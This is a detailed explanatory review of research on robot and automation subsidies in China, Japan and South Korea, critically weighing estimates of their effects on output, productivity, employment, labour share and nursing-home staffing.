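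Ma later worked on the paper with Yuxiao Hu, and their joint version kept the main conclusion that robot subsidies raise output and lower productivity. The economist Dan Su reviewed it at a 2025 finance conference. In *Discussion of "How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?"* (2025), Su praised the work but pointed out that the gap between cities that subsidised early and late was already growing before 2014. The late group was also on an upward trend between 2014 and 2016, mostly before its own subsidies began. Both patterns suggest that robotics was taking off in these cities with or without public money. Ma's weighting is meant to deal with this, and three other difference-in-differences methods give results in the same direction. However, none of these methods can rule out that officials introduced subsidies because they expected a local robot boom.

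### Why the same subsidy helps some firms more

Ma's explanation for the growth of large firms is that they can borrow more cheaply. In the model, a firm makes its product by completing many tasks, which range from easy to hard for a robot. It gives robots every task up to a cutoff, J, and leaves the rest to people. The cutoff satisfies

γ(J) = w / ((1 − τ)r + Φ)

Here γ(J) is how much more productive a worker is than a robot on the task at the cutoff, w is the wage, and r is the yearly cost of a robot at the market interest rate. The subsidy rate is τ, and Φ is the extra cost a particular firm faces because it has trouble borrowing.

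Suppose a worker costs 60,000 a year and a robot costs 10,000. A firm that borrows easily (Φ = 0) uses a robot for any task on which a worker does less than six times as much as the robot. If borrowing adds 10,000 to a firm's costs, the robot costs it 20,000, so it uses one only for tasks on which a worker does less than three times as much.

Now the city introduces a 20 per cent subsidy, which takes 2,000 off the market cost of a robot for both firms. The first firm's cost falls from 10,000 to 8,000, and its cutoff rises from 6 to 7.5. The second firm's cost falls from 20,000 to 18,000, and its cutoff rises only from 3 to 3.3. The same subsidy therefore widens the gap between their cutoffs.

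The first firm can then cut its prices further and take customers from the second. The second firm's costs have also fallen, but by less than the market price, so its sales and profits shrink. Some firms in that position close, and some would-be founders never start a firm. This matches Ma's data, in which large firms grew and fewer new firms appeared.

Firms use too few robots because borrowing is costly, and the subsidy brings average use closer to the efficient level. But most of the new robots go to firms that already had plenty, which worsens misallocation. Capital is misallocated when it is in firms where it adds less than it would elsewhere. If one more robot would add 20,000 of output at a firm that struggles to borrow and 10,000 at a firm that doesn't, moving a robot from the second to the first would raise output by 10,000.

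To see which effect is larger, Ma fitted a fuller version of the model to Chinese industry as it was in 2010, when a firm with average assets paid about 50 per cent more to use capital than an unconstrained firm. Ma then simulated subsidies at 2017 robot prices.

| Subsidy rate | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for robots | +13.1% | +28.2% | +65.3% | +113.4% |
| Output | +0.32% | +0.63% | +1.23% | +1.70% |
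| Total factor productivity | −0.52% | −1.11% | −2.40% | −4.11% |
| Welfare | +0.23% | +0.23% | −0.58% | −3.22% |

Subsidies raise output by adding robots to the economy, but they lower productivity by distributing those robots less efficiently. The productivity loss is simulated, and Ma did not measure productivity in the subsidising cities. A 20 per cent subsidy raises average automation from 36 to 58 per cent of the efficient level, but it also makes automation 49 per cent more uneven. The top tenth of firms raise employment by 2.9 per cent, while the bottom half cut it by 0.9 per cent.

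The welfare row adds up the wellbeing of all households, weighted equally. Ma concludes that subsidies above 20 per cent do harm, but welfare in the simulation is already lower at 20 per cent. The figures on either side suggest that the gain turns into a loss at roughly 13 to 15 per cent, so the average Chinese subsidy of 17.5 per cent was probably too high by the model's standard. Workers lose at every rate Ma simulated, because wages fall (by 1.4 per cent with a 20 per cent subsidy) while profits and interest income rise. Lower wages also make it harder for people without wealth to save enough to start or expand a firm, which worsens the misallocation over time. Without this effect, a 20 per cent subsidy would raise output by 1.6 per cent instead of 1.2.

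The model captures only part of what Ma found in the cities. Its top firms add about half as many jobs as Ma estimated for large firms, and its total number of firms falls by 1.3 per cent, much less than the 14 per cent drop in new manufacturers in the cities.

Su's most important objection to the model is about how the subsidy affects the cost of a robot. In Ma's version, the subsidy reduces the market cost but not the firm's extra borrowing cost. If it instead reduces the amount a firm has to borrow, both costs fall by 20 per cent. The struggling firm's cost then falls from 20,000 to 16,000, the same proportion as its rival's, and much of the unevenness disappears. The standard cost-of-capital formula works this way, so the subsidy takes more money off the yearly cost for a firm that has trouble borrowing, but a similar percentage.

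Which version is right depends partly on when the city pays. Dongguan paid its main award after the purchase, so a firm had to finance the full price first, which is closer to Ma's version. A city that paid the robot's seller directly would be closer to the alternative.

Su also asked whether the large firms in Ma's data grew because they could borrow or because they were better run. The distinction matters for policy because growth at better-run firms could raise productivity, but Ma's data are city totals and cannot be used to separate the two explanations. Large firms could also gain most from a subsidy even if everyone borrowed on the same terms, because installing robots involves fixed costs, such as redesigning a production line, that a big firm can spread over more output. Su suggested testing subsidies aimed at small or financially constrained firms, which the model does not cover,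 and noted that the model also leaves out the preference for local robots.

### More jobs, but a smaller share for workers

Cheng, Drozd and colleagues studied the labour share instead of employment. They used a 2018 survey of 1,618 manufacturers in five provinces, which recorded each firm's spending on robots and computer-controlled machines, and the subsidies it received for them, from 2015 to 2017. Only 171 firms had bought such machines, and 37 of those had received a subsidy, which covered 12 per cent of the cost on average. Some firms missed out because their city subsidised only domestic robots or had used up its budget. The subsidised firms had 791 workers on average, compared with 307 in the whole sample.

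A firm with a popular new product might raise its profit margins and buy robots at the same time, so its labour share would fall even if the robots had no effect. The researchers therefore used differences in subsidy rates as an instrument for automation spending. They first estimated how much more firms spent on automation per production worker when their subsidy rates were higher, after removing average differences between cities and between industries. They then estimated how the labour share changed with the part of this spending explained by the subsidy.

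In the preferred estimate, each percentage point of subsidy lowered a firm's labour share by about 0.27 percentage points, so an average subsidy of 12 per cent would lower it by about 3 points. Subsidies for ordinary machinery showed no clear effect.

The elasticity of substitution between workers and automation capital calculated from these results is 3.8. This means that if robots become 1 per cent cheaper, firms use 3.8 per cent more of them per production worker. Cheaper robots reduce the labour share when the elasticity is above 1, because firms increase their use of robots by more than enough to offset the lower price.

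Suppose a firm spends 75 per cent of its production budget on workers and 25 per cent on robots, and robots become 10 per cent cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution between robots and workers were 1, the firm would use 11 per cent more robots per worker, and the split in spending would not change. At an elasticity of 3.8, it would use 49 per cent more robots per worker. Spending on robots would rise by about 34 per cent relative to wages, and the workers' share would fall from 75 to 69 per cent.

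This is compatible with Ma's finding that large firms hired more people. Employment at those firms rose by 5.8 per cent, but revenue by 7.8 per cent. If pay per worker did not change and value added grew in line with revenue, a labour share of 48.5 per cent would have fallen to about 47.6 per cent despite the hiring.

A high elasticity of substitution between robots and workers makes job gains harder to achieve. As in the model that Criscuolo and colleagues used for the British grants, a firm adds jobs only if customers respond to lower prices more strongly than the firm substitutes machines for people. Cheng, Drozd and colleagues set the customers' response at about 4, based on firms' profit margins. This is barely above the substitution elasticity of 3.8, which implies little change in a firm's total employment. Ma's model sets the customers' response at 7, so a firm with cheaper robots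 takes many more sales from its rivals and hires more people. The jobs that Ma finds at large firms may therefore have come partly from smaller firms that lost customers or never opened.

The elasticity estimate of 3.8 comes from only 143 firms. The researchers first used each firm's own subsidy rate as the instrument, but it predicted purchases poorly. Its F-statistic, which measures an instrument's strength and should be at least 10 by the usual rule of thumb, was 4.9. When they used the average rate for each city and industry instead, the F-statistic rose to 14.9 and the elasticity barely changed. That result holds only for purchases made in 2017; with purchases from all three years, the F-statistic was 2.9.

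The calculation also requires guessing what the labour share would be without automation. At 60 per cent, which fits the researchers' model best, the elasticity is 3.8, and at the textbook value of 66 per cent it is about 3. Both are far above 1, so the conclusion that automation lowers the labour share is more certain than the exact elasticity. It would be a more serious problem if officials had favoured firms whose labour share was falling for other reasons. The researchers found no sign of this in official documents, and controlling for firm size and party connections did not change the result.

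### Making credit cheaper instead

If smaller firms don't automate because they have trouble borrowing, a government could subsidise credit as well as machines. China began doing this in 2007 to help firms import advanced equipment that domestic manufacturers could not yet make. Firms that bought a product on an official list could get low-interest loans from a state policy bank and refunds of part of their interest. The list included robots and many other kinds of capital goods.

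Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Gains from Targeting?*, studied this program with data on thousands of manufacturers from 2002 to 2013. They measured each firm's exposure by the share of its earlier equipment imports that later appeared on the list, and compared more and less exposed firms before and after 2007. Because these imports predated the program, firms could not have chosen them in order to qualify. But exposure does not show whether a firm received a subsidy.

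Exposed firms borrowed 6 per cent more than others, at interest rates 0.9 percentage points lower. They also invested more, sold more, hired more people and paid higher wages. Firms that had faced the most trouble borrowing gained the most in output and profitability, and private firms gained more than state-owned ones in profitability and jobs. The program did not cover firms that import parts for assembly and re-export, and a placebo test on those firms showed none of these effects.

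This is the opposite of Ma's finding that large firms gain most, and the design of the subsidies may explain the difference. A robot subsidy lowers the price of the machine, while the import program also lowered the cost of borrowing, which holds small firms back in Ma's model. It also paid for foreign machines that China could not make, whereas many city subsidies steered buyers towards local ones. But the studies cover different periods, machines and firms, so the comparison is only suggestive.

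The size of the gains is uncertain. Huang, Wang and Zhu report that a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure (a typical difference between firms) came with only 0.15 per cent more investment and 0.03 per cent more borrowing. They also report a 1.39 per cent rise in the marginal revenue product of capital, the extra revenue a firm earns from one more yuan of equipment, and interpret this as better use of capital. Easier credit would normally lower this figure, because a firm that can borrow more buys less profitable machines. The rise may mean that the imported machines were better than the firms' existing ones, or that demand for these firms' products was growing for other reasons.

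### Productivity at listed companies

None of these studies shows that city robot subsidies made firms more productive. Evaluations of Made in China 2025 as a whole have looked at productivity directly, though they cover a much wider set of subsidies. In *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, Branstetter and Li (2022) examined manufacturers listed on the stock market. They counted a firm as part of the plan if its annual report mentioned the plan, and they also examined the smaller group of these firms that reported receiving related government money.

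*Has "Made in China 2025" Caused China's Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?*, a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, describes results for 1,657 firms between 2011 and 2018. Firms in the plan were already larger and more productive than others before it began. Afterwards, they received more innovation subsidies than similar firms but not more subsidies in total, so the plan seems to have redirected existing subsidies. They spent more on research relative to sales, but the researchers found no clear gains in patents, labour productivity or total factor productivity.

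Mentioning the plan in an annual report is only a rough sign that a firm received support. Some firms may have mentioned it to please officials or investors, and including them would make any real effect look smaller. The data also stop in 2018, which is early for research spending to pay off. Still, listed firms usually find it easier to raise money than unlisted ones, so they are the kind that gains most in Ma's model. If subsidies did little for productivity at these firms, the claim that they raised it elsewhere needs separate evidence.

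Another study by Branstetter and co-authors is more relevant to automation because it separates out subsidies for upgrading industry and equipment. These did not raise firms' productivity between 2007 and 2018. Subsidies overall went more often to less productive firms, and productivity growth was lower after firms received them. Employment rose in the year a firm received a subsidy, but part of that increase came from subsidies meant to support jobs, so it is not evidence that new machines created work.

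## Japan's incentives for factory robots and nursing-home robots

The evidence of a worker shortage is stronger for Japan than it was for Dongguan. By 2024, 29.3 per cent of Japan's population was 65 or older, and its working-age population was shrinking. Researchers have studied the effects of robots under two Japanese programs, a tax incentive for factory equipment and a set of local subsidies for robots in nursing homes. In both cases they used the program's rules as an instrumental variable and concluded that robots added jobs. Both instruments have weaknesses that leave the size of the effect in doubt.

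### A tax incentive that larger firms had for three years

From 20 January 2014 to 31 March 2017, any company or sole trader that kept full accounts could qualify for the incentive in two ways. It could buy the latest model of a machine, if that model was at least 1 per cent more productive on average and cost at least 1.6 million yen (about $16,000). Alternatively, it could submit an investment plan for equipment that would improve its profits, according to a government leaflet of the time. Industrial robots qualified, as did most other machinery and some buildings and software.

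Firms chose between a faster deduction and a tax credit, at rates set out by Japan's National Tax Agency:

| Date of purchase | Cost deductible at once | Or tax credit |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 to March 2016 | 100% | 5% |
| April 2016 to March 2017 | 50% | 4% |

The credit could not exceed 20 per cent of the firm's corporate tax for the year. Under Braun's assumptions, deducting the whole cost of a 100,000 machine at once is worth 4,541 more than ordinary ten-year depreciation, so the deduction, like the credit, amounted to a discount of about 5 per cent.

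Small firms already had a similar incentive. Since 1998 they had been able to deduct an extra 30 per cent of a machine's cost or take a 7 per cent credit, and from April 2017 a successor scheme gave them a full deduction or a credit of 7 to 10 per cent. Larger firms had such an incentive only from 2014 to 2017. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots on Sale*, used this difference to estimate the incentive's effect on robot purchases, sales and jobs.

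### What happened to robot purchases

No dataset recorded which Japanese firms had bought robots, so the researchers commissioned a survey. In early 2022 a credit-rating company wrote to 13,000 manufacturers with at least 50 employees and asked their accounting departments to list the robots in their asset registers by year of purchase, back to 2010. The company then matched the answers to its own records of each firm's sales and employment.

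Only 1,681 firms replied, a response rate of 12.9 per cent. To find out whether these firms were unusual, the researchers sent reminders to a random half of those that had not yet answered. The reminders raised the response rate from 10.8 to 14.9 per cent, and the additional respondents had bought about as many robots as the others. This suggests that the low response rate did not greatly distort the robot counts, but the sample was too small to show whether robot prices differed between the two groups. The questionnaire left out machines that firms had since scrapped, so it probably missed more of the robots bought around 2010 than of those bought later.

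The typical purchase was a single robot for 8.8 million yen. The researchers compared each firm with itself over time, removed changes common to all firms in a given year, and estimated how outcomes changed with the share of a machine's cost that the firm could deduct early. The table gives the estimates for a rise in that share from zero to 100 per cent, as larger firms got in January 2014. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

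| Outcome | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying a robot in a given year | +2.5 percentage points | 0.8 |
| Employment | +2.0% | 0.6 |
| Sales | +5.3% | 1.2 |

Robot purchases rose, and the estimated increase is more than three times its standard error. But the increase was small in absolute terms, at one extra robot buyer a year for every 40 firms.

### Too many jobs for so few robots

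Dividing the rise in employment by the rise in robot buying gives an estimate of the effect of robots themselves, provided the tax incentive affected jobs only through robots. If the incentive led 2.5 per cent of firms to buy a robot and raised employment across all firms by 2 per cent, those buyers must have become much larger. The estimate is 0.779 in logarithms (standard error 0.351), which means that buying a robot more than doubles a firm's workforce. For sales it is 2.103 (0.811), an eightfold increase, which is not plausible for a firm that bought one robot for 8.8 million yen.

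The most likely explanation is that the incentive covered nearly all machinery. If a newly eligible firm used it to buy a lathe and hired two people to run it, the calculation would count those jobs as an effect of robots. The incentive also left firms with more cash, which they could spend on anything. The 2 per cent rise in employment may be a fair estimate of the whole incentive's effect, but it is weak evidence about the effect of robots.

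A second version of the calculation uses the value of the robots instead of a yes-or-no measure, and gives 0.101 for employment (0.044) and 0.271 for sales (0.068). Adachi and colleagues take this to mean that spending 10 per cent more on robots raises employment by 1.0 per cent and sales by 2.7 per cent. However, their table gives the unit as 10 million yen. If that is right, spending 10 million yen on robots, slightly more than one typical purchase, would raise employment by about a tenth, or nine people at a typical firm in the sample, which had 88 workers. The two readings imply very different effects, and both assume that the incentives affected firms only through robots.

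The event study avoids that assumption by leaving out the tax incentive. It follows firms from five years before their first recorded robot purchase to five years after, and compares them with firms that had not bought one. Employment did not fall when the robot arrived, and it rose significantly one to three years later, along with sales. The paper shows these results only in charts, whose scale stops at about 10 per cent in either direction. An effect of under 10 per cent is believable and much smaller than a doubling of the workforce.

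The event study cannot rule out that the buyers were about to grow anyway, as the French robot importers were. Buyers and non-buyers did not differ significantly in the years before the purchase, but the researchers calculated that their test had only an even chance of detecting the kind of earlier trend they were worried about. Firms that had bought robots told the researchers that they had planned in advance to move workers from the robot's tasks to other work. This is consistent with the absence of job losses, but it does not show whether the robots caused the later hiring.

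### Were larger firms growing anyway?

The tax estimates have a similar problem, because they compare larger firms with small ones during a period when the two groups were following different trends. Between 2009 and 2016 labour productivity rose by 32 per cent at large manufacturers and by 6 per cent at small ones, according to Japan's Small and Medium Enterprise Agency (2020). The yen also fell sharply from 2013, which helped exporters, and exporters tend to be large.

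The design's one good defence against other explanations is that larger firms lost the incentive in 2017. A steady trend in their favour would therefore not match the incentive's timing, but a boom that happened to run from about 2013 to 2017 would.

The study is also unclear about which firms it treats as large. It describes a small firm as one with capital of no more than 100 million yen and no more than 1,000 employees, and its chart of tax rates divides firms at 1,000 workers. But according to Japan's agriculture ministry, the successor scheme applies the 1,000-worker limit only to companies without share capital and to sole traders. Nine in ten of the firms that answered the survey had fewer than 300 workers in 2010, and probably only a dozen or so had more than 1,000. If the researchers assigned tax rates by number of workers, the whole comparison depends on that dozen, and medium-sized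 firms with a lot of capital are in the wrong group. If they assigned them by capital, the comparison is much sounder.

### Who claimed the incentive

Orihara and Suzuki (2021), in *Windfalls?*, used confidential tax-return data on the same 2014 incentive and found that only 25 per cent of firms claimed it. Firms that could easily borrow claimed it more often than financially constrained ones, but did not necessarily invest more. In the version they published two years later, they add that constrained firms did invest more when they claimed. Most of the benefit therefore went to the firms least likely to change their plans. Criscuolo and colleagues suspected something similar about large firms in Britain. Ma's model of robot subsidies in China also predicts that well-financed firms gain most, though there they also buy more machines.

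*Claiming Tax Incentives* (Orihara and Suzuki 2025) examines productivity, which the earlier *Robots on Sale* leaves for future research. Firms that claimed the incentive spent more on equipment than before but on average became no more productive, even though one of the two ways to qualify was to buy the latest model of a machine.

Some of the benefit also went to firms that claimed nothing. Koizumi (2023) used records of who supplies whom to study a Japanese bonus-depreciation scheme for small and medium-sized firms. The scheme helped eligible firms, but it helped their direct suppliers, which tended to be large, even more. The study found no effect on the eligible firms' customers. An evaluation that compares eligible small firms with ineligible large ones would understate the effect of such a scheme, because some of the large firms also gain from it.

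Japan brought back a tax incentive for larger firms in 2026. Companies can deduct the whole cost of equipment at once or take a 7 per cent credit (4 per cent for buildings) if the economy minister confirms their plan by March 2029, according to the National Tax Agency. They must plan for a return of at least 15 per cent and invest at least 3.5 billion yen, or 500 million for small firms, according to the economy ministry's Kyushu bureau. The larger sum would buy about 400 robots at the typical price in the survey, so evidence from firms that bought one robot at a time is a poor guide to the scheme's likely effects.

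### Robots in nursing homes

Care workers are scarcer in Japan than factory workers. Long-term care had about twice as many job offers per applicant as the economy as a whole, and the government expects a shortage of 570,000 care workers by 2040. The work is hard and badly paid. In 2017 hourly-paid care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, compared with an average minimum wage of 902 yen, and 14.3 per cent of those who quit gave back pain as a reason.

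Since 2015 the central government has given Japan's 47 prefectures money to improve long-term care, and most of them have spent some of it on subsidies for robots. In 2017 a nursing home could typically get half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000), so the subsidy for a million-yen robot covered only 10 per cent of the price. Prefectures raised the limit to 300,000 yen in 2018. They decided each year how many robots to subsidise and funded homes in the order they applied.

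*Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) covers 857 non-profit nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. About 26 per cent used a robot of some kind, though few of the devices looked like robots in the ordinary sense. The Japanese government counts as a robot any device that senses something, decides what to do and acts on it.

| Type of robot | What it does | Share of homes |
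|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Sensors in a bed pad or camera alert staff when a resident gets up or falls | 14.9% |
| Transfer aid | Helps staff lift residents, for example from bed to wheelchair; some are worn on the body | 7.7% |
| Mobility | Helps residents move, wash or use the toilet | 5.3% |
| Communication | Keeps residents company | 2.8% |

### Prefecture plans as an instrument

Nursing homes that bought robots were larger, with 48 care workers on average against 40 in other homes, and more of them had a human resources manager. They might have had more staff even without robots, so the researchers used the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise per nursing home as an instrument. This ratio ranged from zero to 1.16 and averaged 0.21.

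Suppose one prefecture plans to subsidise a robot for every second nursing home and another plans none. According to the estimates, homes in the first are 21 percentage points more likely to have a robot. If they also employ 6 per cent more care workers than similar homes in the second, and the subsidy affects staffing only through robots, then the whole difference must come from the 21 per cent of homes that have a robot because of the subsidy. Those homes must therefore have about 28 per cent more care workers. Eggleston and colleagues report an effect of this size.

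| Effect of having a robot (in logarithms, standard errors in brackets) | All contracts | Regular staff | Non-regular staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 0.278 (0.074) | −0.078 (0.121) | 1.062 (0.167) |
| Nurses | 0.388 (0.125) | −0.001 (0.115) | 0.784 (0.264) |
| All employees | 0.255 (0.106) | −0.042 (0.135) | 0.760 (0.145) |

The paper reports these numbers directly as percentages, giving 28 per cent more care workers, 39 per cent more nurses and about twice as many non-regular care workers. This approximation understates effects this large. An exact conversion gives 32 per cent more care workers, 47 per cent more nurses and nearly three times as many non-regular care workers.

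All of the increase is in non-regular staff, who work on fixed-term or part-time contracts with fewer benefits. The survey did not record hours, so more staff may not mean more hours of care. The average home had about 29 regular care workers and 12 non-regular ones. Hiring 12 more people at half time would add the hours of 6 full-time workers, but the estimate for regular staff is uncertain enough to allow a loss of up to 8. The researchers acknowledge that total hours may therefore not have changed.

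Revenue grew no faster in nursing homes with robots than in those without (the estimate is 4.4 points lower, with a standard error of 3.9). There was little room for a scale effect, because the government sets prices and the homes could not take in many more residents. Occupancy was about 97 per cent in those offering permanent care. A home probably could not pay for a quarter more staff out of the same income unless the new staff worked short hours or others earned less.

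### Pay, retention and quality of care

Nurses may well have earned less in nursing homes with robots. The published article leaves out most of the wage results, but they are in the appendix to the May 2026 working paper by Eggleston and colleagues. Nurses' monthly pay was about 24 per cent lower (0.269 lower in logarithms, standard error 0.070), or roughly 80,000 yen on an average of 342,000 yen. There was no clear change in care workers' pay. Eggleston and colleagues reported the nurses' result in the abstract of an earlier version and took it as a sign that robots had reduced the burden of care. They suggest that nurses worked fewer night shifts, which pay extra. That may be right, but without data on hours there is no way to tell whether nurses worked fewer night shifts or had worse contracts.

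About a third of nursing-home managers said that keeping staff was a problem. Having a robot made a manager 26 percentage points less likely to say so (standard error 12), but measured turnover of care workers did not change significantly.

The study has no direct measure of the quality of care. The same researchers followed a different group of homes between 2020 and 2022. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) found that homes with robots restrained residents less often and had fewer cases of pressure ulcers, and that their staff spent more of their effort on work that needs a human touch. In a summary of that study, Lee and colleagues also report more falls in homes with mobility robots, perhaps because frail residents tried to do more than they safely could. These findings are associations, and well-run homes may both buy robots and look after residents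 better.

### Where the nursing-home estimates are weakest

The study described in Stanford's news article *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage* (2026) uses one year of data, and its survey does not allow homes to be followed from one year to the next, so there is no way to check whether the homes that bought robots were already hiring. The article says that comparing "staffing trends" let the researchers "confidently isolate" the effect of robots, but the study has no data on trends.

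The instrument has a more basic problem. According to the working paper's appendix, municipalities ask nursing homes whether they plan to buy robots and send the totals to the prefecture, which uses them to plan its subsidies. A prefecture where many homes already intend to buy robots will therefore plan more subsidies. If those homes are also expanding, or run by more ambitious managers, the instrument brings back the bias it was supposed to remove. Eggleston and colleagues checked whether 20 characteristics of the prefectures, such as unemployment and the shortage of care workers, predicted which of them offered subsidies. Hardly any did, but with only 47 prefectures the test would miss all but the strongest links.

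The estimate also changes a great deal as the researchers adjust for more differences between homes. If the instrument were as good as random, the estimate would stay about the same.

| Adjusting for | Effect on care workers (logarithms) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.469 | 0.375 |
| Prefecture characteristics | −0.112 | 0.155 |
| Also location and type of home | −0.045 | 0.108 |
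| Also number of residents at each level of need | +0.284 | 0.113 |
| Also equipment, management and local labour shortages | +0.278 | 0.074 |

The job gains appear only in comparisons of homes with the same number of residents at each level of need. This comparison is sensible because a bigger home needs more staff. But since the gains disappear without it, homes in prefectures with generous plans must have differed from others in the number or needs of their residents, and they may also have differed in ways the survey did not record.

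An early version of the study reached a different conclusion. The abstract of Stanford HAI's *The Impact of Robots on Staffing in Nursing Homes* (May 2020) reported "little causal impact on overall staffing or wages" and higher turnover among regular care workers. Both versions used 2017 data, with the subsidies as an instrumental variable. The researchers tried to repeat the analysis for 2018, but by then so many prefectures offered subsidies that the differences between them no longer predicted who bought robots.

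The central fund that paid for the robot subsidies also paid for recruiting care workers and improving buildings, so prefectures that spent more on robots may also have spent more on recruitment, which could have affected staffing. The researchers adjust for both kinds of spending, which deals with the most obvious version of this problem. In 2016 the central government also offered up to 3 million yen per home for robots, thirty times the usual prefectural limit for one machine. If homes in some prefectures were better at getting that money, part of the apparent effect of the small prefectural subsidies came from the larger central one.

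It is reasonable to believe that robots did not reduce the number of people working in these nursing homes, and that part-time work became more common. The claim that robots increased staff by a quarter or more needs better evidence.

### Would the same happen without a shortage?

Suppose a nursing home wants 50 care workers but can find only 42. If robots reduce the number it needs to 45, it will still employ all 42 and have 5 fewer vacancies. A home that could fill all 50 posts would cut 5 jobs after buying the same robots.

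Improving the job also matters more when workers are scarce. In a 2020 survey by Eggleston and colleagues, 86 per cent of more than 700 managers agreed that wearable lifting robots eased the physical strain on workers. If less strain persuades people to stay who would otherwise leave, a home with unfilled posts ends up with more staff, while a home with plenty of applicants gains little except perhaps lower recruitment costs.

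The nursing-home results probably apply best to countries that, like Japan, are short of carers and fix the price of care, which is roughly what the researchers claim. They are a weak guide to places where carers are easy to find.

The case is less clear for factories. Employment also grew at firms that used robots in Spain, where unemployment was high for much of the period, so firms with robots can grow without a shortage of workers. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots and Employment*, even found that falling robot prices raised employment in Japan over a longer period. But firms that struggle to hire have a reason to retrain the people a robot replaces, and that may be why the Japanese firms that planned such moves in advance did so. Dongguan's employers also complained of a shortage, yet most of them let workers leave and did not train those who stayed.

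## South Korea's cut to its automation tax credit

South Korea had 1,012 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023, more than any other country, according to ITIF's *Hyundai Motor's Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea's Real AI Challenge* (2026). In 2002 the government began giving firms a tax credit for buying robots. In 2018, the year after Japan ended its incentive for larger firms, Korea reduced the credit for larger firms and left it unchanged for small ones. If the credit led firms to buy robots, the larger firms should have bought fewer after the cut.

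### A smaller credit for larger firms

The credit covered robots, computer-controlled machine tools, automatic warehouses and a long list of other productivity equipment, including machines for making chips. Braun gives the rates:

| Firm size | Until 2017 | From 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% |
| Medium-sized | 5% | 3% |
| Large | 3% | 1% |

The average Korean-made robot cost about $22,000, so the change cost a buyer about $440 per robot. Some accounts overstate the cut. ITIF's *Industries Impacted by Quasi-Robot Tax in South Korea Reduced Industrial Robot Installations* (2026) reports that the credit for large firms fell from 7 to 3 per cent, twice the real reduction.

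To count as small, a firm had to be independent, with assets below 500 billion won and annual sales below a limit of roughly 80 to 150 billion won ($70 million to $140 million), depending on its industry. A company under these limits that belonged to a big business group therefore lost part of its credit, while an independent one of similar size kept all of it.

The cut was part of President Moon Jae-in's effort to reduce inequality and help smaller firms compete, and had little to do with robots. Moon took office in May 2017, after his predecessor's impeachment, and his government also raised the top rate of income tax, taxed large shareholders more heavily and cut research credits for large firms. The press focused on the automation credit because Bill Gates had called for a tax on robots a few months earlier. Yoon's 2017 Korea Times article, *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot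 tax'*, described the plan as a move that might slow automation. An industry source quoted there and in the marketing publication WARC acknowledged that it was not a direct tax on robots but considered it a similar kind of policy. After the cut, Korea still subsidized automation by large firms, but less generously.

### Fewer robots than Japan

Holtmann, Braun and colleagues studied the reform in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (2025), and Braun's thesis contains a fuller version of their work. They had no data on which firms bought robots, so they started with counts of new robots by industry from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body.

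From 2018 to 2021, Korean industries installed about 28 per cent fewer robots than they would have if they had kept pace with the same industries in Japan. That figure comes from the thesis's introduction. Its results section reports 30.2 per cent, with a plausible range of 3 to 50 per cent. The thesis also estimates the shortfall at 547 robots per industry each year, but that estimate is not statistically significant.

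The comparison is also flawed because its equation includes a term for Korea after 2018 but none for Korea in general. It therefore measures the gap between the two countries after the reform instead of how much the gap changed. This probably matters little, because Korea's yearly installations had caught up with Japan's by about 2010.

The researchers also compared industries within Korea, and found that robot installations fell more where the reform affected a larger share of firms. Each extra percentage point of affected firms came with about 7 per cent fewer installations, so an industry with ten points more would have installed about half as many robots as otherwise. An effect this large is hard to believe, because a loss of $440 per robot is unlikely to cause it on its own.

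### How two points could matter so much

Under the standard formula for the cost of capital, losing two percentage points of credit raises the annual cost of a machine by about 2.6 per cent. For this to reduce installations by 28 per cent, firms would have to buy roughly 12 per cent fewer robots for every 1 per cent rise in cost. Cheng and colleagues' estimate for China, which is already high, is 3.8 per cent.

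A small fall in the number of robots in use can cause a much larger fall in installations, which makes the two figures easier to reconcile. Suppose Korean factories have 1,000 robots and replace the 100 that wear out each year. With an elasticity of 3.8, a 2.6 per cent rise in cost reduces the number they want to about 905, so they buy only 5 in the first year and about 90 a year after that. Over four years they buy roughly 277 robots instead of 400, a fall of 31 per cent, although the number in use has fallen by less than 10 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, purchases over the same period would fall by only 8 per cent.

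A two-point cut could produce a fall of 28 per cent only if firms respond strongly to price. Most of the fall should also come early, but Korea's shortfall against Japan lasted until 2021. Firms may have adjusted slowly, since a factory cannot easily abandon an automated line halfway through building it. Small firms kept their full credit, so larger firms must have cut back by more than the average.

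Braun cites a study by Eichfelder and colleagues of a similar cut, in which the end of a 40 per cent bonus depreciation reduced investment by 17 to 20 per cent. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, such a bonus is worth nearly as much as two points of credit. Braun also suggests that the South Korean reform changed what firms expected from the new government. A company that expected further tax rises might have held back over much more than $440 a robot. In that case, the 28 per cent includes firms' response to the change of government as well as to the change in the credit.

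### Other reasons for the fall

The cut may not have caused the fall in installations, which began in 2017, when the government announced the cut but the old rates still applied. Firms had good reason to bring purchases forward to that year, which should have raised installations. Either the announcement alone discouraged firms from buying or something else was already reducing demand.

At the same time, the credit for safety equipment also fell by two percentage points, and the top rate of corporate tax rose by three. Lee, in *If Corporate Tax Burden Decreases by 1%P, Facility Investment Increases by 6.3%*, reports a Korea Economic Research Institute analysis in which spending on facilities fell in both 2018 and 2019, after the corporate tax rise. Holtmann and colleagues excluded firms with operating profits above 300 billion won from their firm-level analysis because the new top rate applied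 to them. They could not exclude those firms from the robot counts, which cover whole industries, and Korea's largest manufacturers are among its main robot buyers.

A slump in electronics is harder to rule out. Robots in Korea are concentrated in electronics and cars, and electronics firms spend heavily when they build new chip or display plants and much less once the plants are finished. Half the observations in the researchers' sample come from industries that installed 75 or fewer robots a year, but the highest figure was almost 17,000, so one or two industries dominate the comparison with Japan. That comparison accounts for a worldwide downturn, but not for the end of a building boom that only Korea had. The gap lasted four years, which is some evidence against a short slump. Repeating the estimate without electronics would test this directly.

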